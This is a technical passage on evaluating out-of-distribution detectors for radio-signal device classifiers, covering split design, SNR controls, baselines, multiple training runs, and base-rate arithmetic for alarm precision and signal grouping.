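A useful test separates new devices from new conditions, which requires planning the recordings. Suppose an engineer records ten devices on each of four days at each of three sites. Training might use eight devices, three days and two sites, with some recordings from these kept back for testing. The remaining data then supplies the other groups:

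| Test recordings | What a rejection means |
|---|---|
| Known device, familiar day and site | A false alarm |
| Known device, new day or site | A false alarm if the classifier is right, a useful warning if it is wrong |
| Unknown device, familiar day and site | A correct detection of a new device |
| Unknown device, new day or site | A correct detection, but perhaps only of the new conditions |

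Reporting each group separately lets readers apply either definition of OOD. For the second group, the report should also give separate rejection rates for right and wrong answers. If the sensor's receiver or microphone is likely to be replaced, the engineer should add a second one in the same way as a new site. The engineer should split the data by whole recordings before cutting them into windows or adding noise, so that near-copies don't end up on both sides of the split.

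A detector can also score well just by rejecting weak signals if the unknown devices are further away than the known ones. Calculating AUROC within narrow SNR bands compares known and unknown signals of similar quality. The share of known signals rejected in each band, at one fixed threshold, shows how often a known device would be wrongly rejected as it moves away. That threshold should be set on data from earlier days, as it would be in use.

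Every comparison should include two baselines, MSP and a plain feature distance such as KNN with a fixed k or the distance to the nearest class mean, to show whether a more elaborate method adds anything. SNR alone is a useful third baseline, because if it separates known from unknown devices, the test is too easy.

A detector should be tested on several trained networks and several sets of unknown devices. Krumpl and colleagues argue that a single trained model shows only a small part of how a detector behaves, and they call for tests on many. With ten devices, holding out a different two each time gives five splits, and three random seeds per split make 15 classifiers. Hold-out tuning with six variants per split adds 30 networks, for 45 in total. The simulated unknowns used for tuning must come from the eight training devices, never from the two reserved for the test. If a complex detector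 beats MSP and the plain distance in only a few of the 15 runs, one of those simpler detectors is the safer choice.

### How many alarms are real?

Even a detector that passes this test may be unusable if unknown signals are rare. Suppose a receiver processes 100,000 signals, of which 100 come from unknown devices, and the detector has an FPR95 of 30%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known signals, it accepts 30 of the unknown signals and flags the other 70. It also rejects 5% of the 99,900 known signals, which produces 4,995 false alarms. Only 70 of the 5,065 alarms, or 1.4%, are real.

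Lowering the FPR95 barely helps, because the threshold fixes the number of false alarms. Even if the detector caught all 100 unknown signals, only 2.0% of the alarms would be real. A benchmark with equal numbers of known and unknown inputs, such as *TS-OOD*, doesn't reveal this problem. With 50,000 unknown signals out of 100,000, the same detector, catching 70% of them, would raise 35,000 real alarms and 2,500 false ones, so 93% would be real.

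A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unknown signals. If the threshold accepted 99.9% of about 100,000 known signals, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms. If it still caught 30 unknown signals, 23% of its alarms would be real. Test reports should therefore give the share of unknown signals caught at false alarm rates of 1% and 0.1% as well as 5%. Setting a threshold for the 0.1% rate takes a lot of data, because 0.1% of a validation set of 1,000 known signals is a single signal.

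Grouping successive signals can help much more if the errors are independent. Suppose every device sends its signals in groups of ten, and the system raises an alarm only if it rejects at least five in a group. With independent errors, it would falsely reject about 0.006% of known groups and catch 95% of unknown ones. The 100,000 signals form 9,990 known groups and 10 unknown ones, so the system would catch nine or ten unknown groups and raise fewer than one false alarm on average.

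In practice, signals in the same group often share errors. In the extreme case, the detector makes the same decision about all ten signals in a group. It then rejects 5% of the known groups, about 500, and catches seven of the ten unknown ones, so the share of alarms that are real returns to 1.4%. Grouping can average out brief noise, but it can't correct a detector that rejects every signal from a known device after a change of receiver, or one that accepts every signal from a particular unknown device. Overlapping windows also add less information than separate signals, because they share most of their data.

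The system also needs a way to identify signals from the same transmitter. Grouping them by predicted device is risky because the classifier may assign an unknown transmitter's signals to several known devices or mix them with genuine ones. Grouping also delays the alarm. The engineer can measure the benefit of grouping by counting false alarms per hour or per session on days not used for training or tuning.

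These scores do not protect against someone who shapes the signal to deceive the system. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors, including these four, on images altered to fool the classifier, and judged none adequate (*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, 2024).
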